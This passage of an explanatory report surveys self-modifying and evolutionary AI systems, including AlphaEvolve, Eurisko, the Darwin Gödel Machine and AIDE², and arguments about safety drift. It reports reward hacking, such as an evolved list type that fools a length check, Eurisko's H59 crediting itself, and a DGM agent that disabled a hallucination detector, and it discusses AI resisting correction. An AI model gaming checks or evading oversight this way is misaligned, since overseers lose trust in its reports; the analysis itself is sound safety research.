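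Exact evaluators are often slow. For another problem, the team wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used exact fractions. A search can use the fast one to find promising candidates as long as they must pass the exact one to be accepted, much as NASA's team simulated antennas before measuring one.

### From small cases to proofs

Programs that search for one good object can get long and obscure. On a problem about spreading points over a sphere, many of them had separate code for particular numbers of points and then ran an optimisation routine. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a pattern people could understand, they asked for a single program that worked at every size and scored it over a range of sizes. They found that showing the model earlier solutions only for small sizes produced more general and more interpretable programs,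 which they summed up as "less is more". One likely reason is that a program that just stores the small solutions scores badly on the large sizes.

They tested the approach on a classic puzzle that asks how far a stack of n identical blocks can lean over the edge of a table without toppling. The answer, in block lengths, is

½ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n)

With four blocks this is 25/24, so the top block can lie entirely beyond the edge. The researchers disguised the puzzle as a bare scoring function, because a language model might otherwise recall the answer. Within a few rounds AlphaEvolve wrote a program based on this sum. A mathematician can read the program and see that it works for every n, which testing could not establish.

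Harder constructions need a real proof. In one problem, the points have three coordinates, each a whole number from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and the arithmetic wraps round at p. The aim is to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of this size:

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The researchers gave constructions like this to Deep Think, a reasoning system built on Gemini, which derived formulas for their sizes and wrote proofs of them. The researchers then compared the formulas with actual counts for several primes. In one case they also used AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, to turn the proof into a formal proof, which the proof checker Lean accepted.

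This chain failed in four dimensions because Deep Think's proof drew on a much deeper part of number theory and was too hard for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate size, which the researchers couldn't compare with exact counts, so they checked the proof by hand. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it themselves and found a better construction, which they could prove correct.

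### Where the mathematicians' effort went

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 university mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A language model wrote most of their code, including the first draft of the evaluator. Much of the remaining work was finding out what the evaluator should reward. One participant said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes", and another often found that a run that seemed to be going well was cheating.

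AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but an evolved program can return something the evaluator was not designed to handle. One program defined a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it, so an evaluator that checked the list's length could get a wrong answer. Converting every output to plain numbers before scoring it would prevent this, but someone has to anticipate the problem.

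The score must also guide the search. One mathematician was looking for a small number of planes that together cut every edge of a many-dimensional shape. The score counted only whole planes, so it didn't show how close a failed attempt had come. GenProg had the same problem with a single failing test. The mathematician asked for partial scores and considered giving credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A member of AlphaEvolve's team then proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would let the search try incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones.

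A second language model looked for known loopholes in each setup before the search began. Participants found this helpful, but reward hacking remained common. The participants learned to run short experiments, look for cheating, fix the evaluator and start again before committing to a run of several days.

Participants relied little on reading the evolved programs. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long, so they mostly judged progress from the scores, the objects the programs produced and pictures of those objects. Checking the results therefore protected them more than readable code did. The study is small, and some of the people who built the system helped write it, but they have no obvious motive to exaggerate how often the system cheats.

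### Evolved code in Google's own systems

Reading was much easier for a short rule that AlphaEvolve produced for Google's data centres. A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, that processing power is stranded. The evolved rule gives each suitable machine a priority:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms are smallest when c equals m, so the rule favors machines where the job would take similar shares of both resources.

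Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free gets a priority of −2.5, because c and m are both 0.25. A machine with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free gets −4.875, so Borg would rank the first machine higher. On the second machine, the job would leave 28 gigabytes free but only 2 processors to use them. A reader can also see that the rule divides by zero if a job needs no processing or no memory, so the surrounding software must never pass it such a job.

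Novikov and colleagues report four uses of AlphaEvolve on Google's own systems:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for placing jobs in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average | Simulation with recent workloads that the search had not used, then measurements after installation |
| Rule for dividing up a large calculation in Gemini's training | Calculation 23% faster, total training time 1% shorter | Timing on input sizes held out from the search |
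| Arithmetic circuit in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip | Removed unnecessary bits | Verification of the circuit's function and review by chip designers |
| Compiler-generated code for running a language model | Main calculation 32% faster, surrounding steps 15% faster | Random inputs during the search, then experts confirmed it for all possible inputs |

These checks are much stronger than those on Sakana's first kernels. Google also limited what the first two changes could affect. Borg rules out machines that cannot run a job before it applies the job rule, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to an unsuitable machine. The training rule sets how a calculation is split into pieces and does not change the mathematical operation. Google chose the job rule over a neural network trained for the same task partly because engineers could read, debug and predict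 it. The job rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The circuit was the least important of the four in practice, because other design tools found the same saving independently at a later stage.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes a more ambitious circuit. The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls it "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The update does not explain how engineers checked it. A strange digital circuit isn't necessarily risky, because software can compare its logic with that of a conventional one, as CryptOpt's checker does for programs. But designers who find a circuit counterintuitive depend more on such a comparison and less on their own reading. The update also lists safety measures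 for advanced AI models among AlphaEvolve's uses, without giving details. A complete specification for such measures would be much harder to write than one for an arithmetic circuit.

### How much the loop speeds up progress

Gemini wrote the edits that made its own training faster, which is a form of self-improvement, though a more limited one than in agents that edit their own code. The edits made one calculation 23% faster but cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the calculation took up about 5% of that time. Halving the training time would take 69 further savings of 1% each, and the easiest ones would probably come first. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and wrote that each round of improvement took months.

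Individual tasks can speed up far more. Finding the rule for dividing up Gemini's calculation took days of automated experiments, where engineers had previously needed months. In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind reports a similar saving for cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data to drop when a fast memory fills up. AlphaEvolve found better policies in two days, a task that had previously taken months of human effort.

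The update gives no figure for how much sooner a new Gemini model is ready as a result. The time saved depends on how much of the work an automated evaluator can score, since AlphaEvolve is built for such tasks. Novikov and colleagues call the need for an automated evaluator its main limitation.

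## Agents that rewrite their own code: Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE²

AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the model it uses, but people still wrote the code that runs its search. Some systems go further and edit their own code, which is called self-modification. One change can then affect how they make later changes. Self-modification also gives a program new ways to interfere with its own score, as a researcher at Stanford University found in the early 1980s.

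### Eurisko and the heuristic that took credit

In *EURISKO* (1983), Douglas Lenat describes a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games. It applied heuristics, rules of thumb with a condition and an action. One heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Each had a worth of up to 1,000, which recorded how useful it had been and influenced how much the program used it.

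Eurisko stored heuristics in the same form as everything else it worked on, so one heuristic could modify another. In one run, Eurisko replaced an "and" in a successful heuristic's condition with an "or". The new condition marked the heuristic as relevant more often, but it never really was. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever making that replacement in a heuristic's condition.

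Lenat first tried randomly editing heuristics written as ordinary code, but the results were almost always useless. He then split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled fields, so that changing one field usually produced a heuristic that made sense. Language models later solved the same problem by writing edits that resemble a programmer's.

Eurisko's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament for a science-fiction war game, in which each player designed a fleet on a fixed budget. The program simulated battles, changed the losing designs and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured, and it won. Many of its advantages came from loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell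 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat did not mind, because he wanted to win the tournament and it used the same rules as his simulation.

The next loophole was in Eurisko itself. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, and Lenat could not see what made it so good. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Any rule that happens to add its name to that list will gain worth and stay in use.

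Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the heuristics could not change it. Another heuristic was easier to deal with. It recommended deleting every heuristic Eurisko had written, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve the code controlling its main loop. Every attempt caused bugs, which he blamed partly on the program's limited knowledge of programming. Elsewhere in its code, Eurisko sometimes replaced an equality test with a faster but stricter one. This occasionally helped, but most of these changes were errors.

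Lenat reviewed Eurisko's work about every 12 hours of machine time, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the tournament win and the program 40%. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that Eurisko depended heavily on its user to judge its output. This dependence makes its success weaker evidence that a program can improve itself unaided.

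For decades nobody could check the results independently, because Lenat had not released the code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, complains that nobody seemed to have reproduced the results. Some commenters thought reviving such a program would be dangerous. The code turned up in public archives in 2023, and enthusiasts had it running a year later.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

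In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter kind of self-modification. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that making the change will lead to higher expected utility than not making it. Utility is a number that measures how well the program achieves its goals.

This rule would have excluded most of Eurisko's mistakes, although it protects only what the definition of utility includes.

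The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to produce such proofs for useful AI systems. CryptOpt's checker only has to show that two short programs compute the same thing. Proving that an edit improves a coding agent would require predicting how the edit will change a large neural network's behavior on tasks it has not seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a seemingly helpful tool for running tests, which may suit one agent but hinder another.

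Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Sakana AI, therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark score. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) changes an agent's code and then tests whether the changed agent solves more programming tasks. They chose programming because editing one's own code is a programming task. They assume that an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at improving itself.

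### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Each agent in the DGM consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains the prompts, tools and workflow. The DGM changes the code but not the model. The first agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files.

The DGM keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive.
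2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent agent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The evaluator tests the child, which joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The chance of picking an agent as the next parent is proportional to

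weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that the search has not explored much. For example:

| Share of tasks solved | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |

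The search would pick the second agent almost three times as often as the first, although the first scores higher. Even the third has a reasonable chance of being picked.

Testing one agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified costs about $350, so the evaluator tests agents in stages. Every child agent gets ten tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit code. Those that pass get 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive gets another 140.

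After 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among open-source agents designed by people, the best result that the benchmark's organisers had confirmed by then was 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. A second experiment used Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller tasks in several programming languages, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes are readable, and a programmer could have thought of any of them. The best SWE-bench agent can view selected lines and replace an exact piece of text, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. It makes several attempts at a task and uses a language model to choose the best. It also tries again if its patch is empty or changes only the test files.

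The winning agent's Polyglot score also partly reflects overfitting or luck. It scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about 14% on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not noticeably easier for it. No such comparison exists for SWE-bench, because the 50.0% score was measured on 200 tasks that include those that guided the search.

### Baselines and transfer tests

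Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the DGM to find out which parts mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit hampered all the later ones, and the score hardly changed. The SWE-bench winner's ancestors include two agents that scored worse than their parents, which a stricter search might have discarded.

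In the third row, the agent that makes the edits never improves, which isolates the effect of self-modification. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the gain did not require an improving editor. The full DGM also produced more children that could still edit code (51.3% against 32.5%), which fits the idea that better agents make better edits. However, the comparison seems to rest on a single run of each version, and one SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run three times, with an average of 40.7% and little variation.

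They then gave the winning agents other language models and other tasks:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
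| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench does well on these tests. On Polyglot, which was not used to select it, it did almost as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot. This result matters because o1 had seen SWE-bench's private tests when it proposed improvements, so answers to particular tasks could have ended up in an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they read the changes. The Polyglot result is stronger evidence, since memorised SWE-bench answers would be useless on Polyglot.

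The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to other models. It gained little more than one percentage point with either Claude model, so most of its advantage depended on o3-mini, the model used to score it during the search. Zhang and colleagues count these small gains as further evidence of generality, which seems to overstate them.

### A perfect score from a disabled detector

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to correct a fault in the behaviour of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Claims like this are called hallucinations.

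The researchers detected hallucinated tool calls by having the agent's code write special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding hallucinations. If it avoided them, it could earn up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model. Its score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.0.

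The search ran for 150 rounds. One line of agents scored 1.67 without cheating. These agents kept better records of tool use, which made hallucinations easier to detect, and tried remedies such as deleting reports of tool calls that had not happened. This kept false reports out of the output, even if the model still wrote them.

Another agent reached 2.0 after only two changes, but it had not solved the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. With no markers in the record, the model had none to imitate, and the detector found nothing.

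Hiding the scoring code from the agents while they edited themselves did not prevent this kind of hacking. Zhang and colleagues say it happened more often when the agents could see the code, but they do not give the rates. Hiding the code makes an exploit harder to find, but it doesn't help when an ordinary-looking change to the agent happens to break the detector.

This change looked ordinary. It replaced the markers with a tidier record of each tool's name, input and result, and a comment in the code described it as a switch to a structured format. The edit was readable, but its effect on the score depended on code elsewhere, so a reviewer who did not know how the detector worked might well have approved it.

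H59 had succeeded for much the same reason, because it could write to the record that determined its worth. Lenat's remedy would work here too. If a program outside the agent's reach ran the tools and kept the record, no edit to the agent could remove the evidence. The DGM already protects its archive and its rule for picking parents in this way. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by adding a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest.

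### AIDE² and selection on hidden scores

AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026 in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, separates the score an agent works towards from the score that determines whether it survives. In the inner of its two loops, a research agent gets some code and a limited budget and tries to improve the code's public score. The tasks include training small machine-learning models and writing programs for scheduling-type puzzles. When the money runs out, the agent submits one solution, and the evaluator scores it on private data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks.

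In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the code of the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, the next rewrite starts from it. Every version has the same budget per task, so a new version cannot get a higher grade by using a larger budget.

If an agent often picks solutions that do well on the public data by luck, its public scores will be excellent but its grade will be lower, and the outer loop will reject it. Selection therefore works against overfitting in the inner loop. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score. A search that used only the public score could have accepted them.

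The main run lasted eight days. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The private grade is itself a selection score, because the outer agent sees it after every attempt and keeps whatever raises it. Weco therefore also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

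| Benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Higher is better in every row. The final agent clearly improved on the first, including in weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the run. Its lead over the human-designed agent is large on two of the benchmarks and small on the others.

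### Less reward hacking, for unknown reasons

Weco also measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used for selection. As in the company's earlier workshop paper, the researchers compared each kernel's speed by itself with its effect on neural network training. This time they counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster by itself but kept less than half of that speed-up during training, or crashed. The hacking rate was 55% for the first agent, 39% for a version from halfway through the run and 32% for the final one. Weco's human-designed agent also had a rate of 39%.

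The decline is encouraging because the selection score did not directly measure this behaviour. However, there were only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the three rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 hacks. The drop from 21 to 12 is fairly large, but the final agent produced only three fewer hacks than the human-designed one, which could easily be chance. Some of the "hacks" may also be innocent, as in the workshop paper. An agent can also lower its rate without becoming more honest, by producing fewer kernels that pass the 2% threshold.

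Weco did not establish what caused the decline. The hidden grade is a plausible cause, because it favored agents whose solutions held up on private data, and the habits that produce such solutions may carry over to kernels. A more direct possible cause is that every prompt for writing code in the final agent now tells the model that a private test will score the solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. Repeating the kernel test without that instruction would show how much it matters.

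Other parts of the final agent do nothing. One rule lowers the score of any solution that stands out from the other top solutions, to avoid picking one that was merely lucky. But the penalty never changes the ranking, and when Weco replayed the rule on its test runs, it had not altered any choice. The rule is like the useless branches in Langdon's trees, except that it comes with a sensible explanation. Weco admits that the agents are hard to interpret and that nobody knows which components produce the gains.

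The final agent also contains a patch that prevents a bug in one task's private scoring script from failing every test case whenever one case failed. Weco points out that the system repaired the evaluator instead of exploiting it. But the patch shows that an agent's code could affect how the private test ran, and a harmful change might have done so in the same way. The repair could also have raised the agent's grade without making it any better at research, though that would not explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

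The grades are also noisy. Weco describes differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and the seven accepted rewrites gained only about 0.011 each on average. Some of them may have been accepted because of a lucky grade. Such a version then becomes the starting point for later rewrites, and its inflated grade makes real improvements harder to recognise.

It is also unclear how far AIDE² improved *itself*. In the main run, the outer loop always used Weco's human-designed agent with Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The two agents have a similar design, but the improved versions were not used to make further improvements. This setup is closer to the DGM baseline in which the first agent makes every edit.

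Weco tested the missing step separately by putting the halfway version in charge of the outer loop. In three runs of 50 steps, the average grade reached 0.780, against 0.782 with the human-designed agent. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level faster, but Weco calls the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The experiment is good evidence that a search can improve a research agent, but it doesn't yet clearly show that the improved agent speeds up the search.

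All of this comes from one company's study of its own product. Weco has an interest in showing that the method works, although it did publish the inconclusive test and the useless rule. The most important question is how the choice of score affects reward hacking. An independent group could settle it by running the same search twice, selecting once on the private score and once on the public one, and comparing the amount of reward hacking.

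### Hyperagents and editable improvement procedures

The DGM's agents can change their tools and prompts, but people wrote the procedure that picks parents and asks for improvements. Hyperagents, a 2026 system by Jenny Zhang and others, removes part of this restriction by making the procedure that modifies the agents editable too (Yu, Gong and colleagues, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). If the instructions for proposing improvements are poor, the system can rewrite them and use the new ones in later rounds.

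Yu and colleagues used this idea to build HADA, a system that designs optimisation algorithms. A "task agent" edits the algorithm, and a "hyper agent" edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. An edit to the algorithm affects one candidate, while an edit to the hyper agent can affect every later candidate and the hyper agent's own next edit. A mistake in the hyper agent can therefore do more damage and be harder to trace.

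HADA scores an algorithm by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

If an algorithm starts at 100, ends at 20 and could have reached 0, it scores 0.8. No algorithm can legitimately score above 1, so this limit would reveal the most extreme faults, as the proven maximum did for AlphaEvolve.

The hyper agent can access all the editable files, and Yu and colleagues count the code that tests the algorithms as part of the project. They say the hyper agent rarely edits the project itself. But unless something else protects the testing code, an agent could raise its score by changing the test, which Lenat prevented after H59. A system can let agents rewrite how they look for improvements and still keep the scoring on a separate machine that they cannot access.

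### Safety drift over many generations

A self-modifying agent may gradually lose properties that the score does not measure, even if nobody tampers with the score. This is often called safety drift. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety or robustness, the self-modification loop could amplify the resulting problems over generations.

Some of this loss could happen by accident. Suppose an agent asks for permission before it deletes files, the score doesn't measure this, and each edit has a 2% chance of breaking it. After 30 edits, the chance that the safeguard has broken is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. No single edit would look dangerous, and the score would not show that the safeguard was gone.

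Selection can also remove a safeguard that uses up budget. AIDE² repeatedly tried combining several model answers by vote, but never kept the idea. The outer agent wrote in its notes that the extra calls used budget that could have gone to more search steps. A safety review that takes extra calls would face the same pressure if the grade gave no credit for it.

To measure drift, researchers need to give the same safety tests to successive versions of an agent. Weco did this with its kernel test for one behaviour, at three points in one run, and found an improvement. The test did not measure whether the agents became more willing to follow harmful instructions or exceed their permissions. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents and the code changes and found no harmful behaviour, but the scores they report cover programming and hallucinated tool use. Their agents also worked in isolated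 environments with time limits, where many kinds of harm could not have occurred.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding safety to the selection score, which would help prevent both kinds of loss. But the hallucination score was such a safety score, and the agent with the best result had disabled the detector. At least some safety tests therefore need to stay out of the selection. The DGM's archive makes such tests easier to use because it keeps every working version and the edit that produced it. If the latest agent fails a new test, researchers can run the test on its ancestors and find the edit where the failure began.

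## The argument that evolved code is unfit for self-improving AI

The worry about safety drift is much older than the Darwin Gödel Machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an AI safety researcher at what is now MIRI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that evolutionary programming is "intrinsically unsuited" to building a self-improving AI that stays safe. If he was right, better evaluators and more held-out tests would not be enough to keep such a system safe, and nobody should build one by evolutionary search.

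### From tested behaviour to a lost goal

Yudkowsky was writing about what he called Friendly AI, meaning an AI with benevolent goals that stay the same while it improves itself. His passage on evolution is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Evolutionary search selects programs for what they do under the tested conditions.
2. A selected program may therefore do something else as well.
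3. A self-improving AI changes its own code many times, and each change carries this risk.
4. After enough changes, the AI probably no longer has the goal it started with.
5. By then it is also more capable, so it can do more harm and people may be unable to correct it.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. GenProg's patches, for example, passed every test while removing features that no test covered. Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates the problem with a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified 100 held-out photographs correctly, but it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report and warns that the story may be apocryphal. Even if invented, it shows how held-out test data can share a flaw with the training data.

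*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) explains why repetition matters in self-modification. An AI whose plan fails can update its model of the world and try another plan. But an AI modifying itself may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic error, because a bad change could damage the code that would have detected and repaired the mistake.

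They also give a reason to expect an AI's goals to survive self-modification. Gandhi did not want to kill people, so he would have refused a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI should likewise reject changes that would replace its goals, provided it can correctly predict what each change will do. If evolved code is too opaque for the AI to tell how an edit will affect its goals, it cannot screen out the edits that would replace them.

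In the last step, Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, and uses it for the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If k is below 1, a single improvement produces a chain of 1/(1 − k) improvements on average, or about 1,667 when k is 0.9994. If k is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. A tiny increase in k could therefore turn slow progress into very fast progress. Programmers can change a weak AI's code whatever its goals are, but a superhuman AI with the wrong goals might resist being changed, and would probably succeed. The published experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² do not measure k, so they neither support nor refute this step.

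### How small errors compound

If each change independently has probability f of leaving the goal intact, the goal survives n changes with probability fⁿ.

| Probability that one change preserves the goal | After 100 changes | After 1,000 changes | After 1 million changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 99.999999% | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99% |

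Figures such as 37% are probabilities that the whole goal survives, not the fraction of it that remains. A 99% chance that the goal survives a million changes requires an error rate of about one in 100 million per change. By the rule of three, showing that rate through testing would take about 300 million changes without an error.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human survival. People who never aged would still die in accidents eventually. To live a million years, they would have to reduce their yearly risk almost to zero, because even a small risk accumulates over that time.

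However, the formula assumes that every change carries the same risk, independently of the others. Suppose one AI in 100 has a flaw that ruins its goal at the first change, while the other 99 never lose theirs. The risk at the first change is still 1%, but the chance that the goal survives 100 changes is 99% instead of 37%. The risk may also fall as the AI gets better at editing code. If it starts at 1% and halves with every change, the chance that the goal survives any number of changes is about 98%. But a change that weakens the AI's tests can make every later change riskier.

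The formula also leaves out selection. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) mentions ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with usable energy. It has not changed significantly for two billion years, despite random mutation in its genes, because organisms in which it stopped working died or left fewer descendants. Evolution can therefore preserve something almost indefinitely if selection tests for it in every generation. This weakens the claim that evolution's randomness prevents it from preserving a goal. The harder problem is writing a test that measures the goal itself, because selection does not protect anything the test leaves out.

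Nobody has measured how often edits to an AI damage its goals, so the percentages in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Decision trees and genetic algorithms

Yudkowsky later made a milder version of the claim with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning program to judge mortgage applications. The program does not receive the applicants' race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, finding out why may be nearly impossible. If it is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, an auditor might discover that it penalises people who used to live in poor areas.

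They also suggest that AI based on probability theory and explicit goals "seems more amenable" to predictable self-modification than genetic algorithms do. They call this claim controversial and do not try to prove it. They wanted to show that concerns about distant, very powerful AI can already influence which methods researchers choose to develop.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses using evolution to give an AI its goals. He warns that a powerful search may find a design that satisfies the formal criteria but not the intentions behind them. Running candidates to evaluate them is also dangerous, because some may be capable and have the wrong goals. Bostrom had noticed the difficulty of stating the criteria much earlier, in an internet post titled *Re: Genius dogs*. There he considered how somebody with an extremely fast computer might evolve an intelligent neural network.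 The person would need a program that could recognise intelligence, and a standard IQ test would not work, because the search would produce a network that could answer those particular questions but not solve other problems.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, which also quotes Mitchell and Whitby on opaque programs, drew a practical conclusion. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent AI methods and in ways of making opaque methods more transparent. But he added three caveats that also apply to the mortgage example:

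- Transparency may change with size. A system of 200 logical rules might be easier to follow than a probability network with 200 nodes, but it is unclear which would be easier with 100,000 of each.
- The type of method may be a poor guide. Programmers can express the same model of the world as logical rules or as a probability network.
- Some of a system's transparency may come from the software people use to inspect it.

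Evolved programs and formulas are not always opaque. The short formulas that Ferreira and colleagues evolved to explain a huge collection of decision trees are easier to read than the trees themselves, and AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is easier to audit than a large neural network.

The essay also quotes Fleming and Purshouse, who wrote in 2002 that evolutionary methods looked unsuitable for safety-critical uses because their randomness means nobody can guarantee a good enough result. This matters little for a design like NASA's antenna, since engineers can discard a bad result before launch, but it matters more if a system runs the search while in use and installs whatever the search finds.

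### Neural networks raise the same worry

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks that developers train by gradient descent. The software calculates how a tiny change to each number in the network would affect its error on the training examples. It then shifts all the numbers slightly in the directions that reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Gradient descent doesn't need random mutations or crossover, but like evolutionary search, it changes a network based only on its performance on the training examples. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and it is hard to work out what they do.

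The case against evolved code therefore applies to trained networks almost word for word. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) makes the same case without mentioning evolution. It argues that developers produce AI by starting with a random system and repeatedly modifying it towards the desired behaviour, so they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. It adds that such systems are more likely to have undesired consequences, which could be catastrophic if the systems are powerful.

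Yudkowsky also applied the argument to neural networks. In the 2008 passage, he calls them opaque and says that their inventors were not thinking about the long-term problems of safe AI. In a blog post from the same year, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he tells an admirer of neural networks that not knowing how an AI works is bad. He accepts that evolving an AI would work eventually, perhaps with a computer the size of the Moon, but says that its makers could not predict a good outcome. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *counting arguments and ai*, a critical essay).

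The blog post did not predict that neural networks would succeed, although they now underlie the most capable AI systems. Their success counts against the post if one takes it as a forecast that progress would require a theory of intelligence. But that success shows only that people can build capable AI without understanding it, not that such AI is safe.

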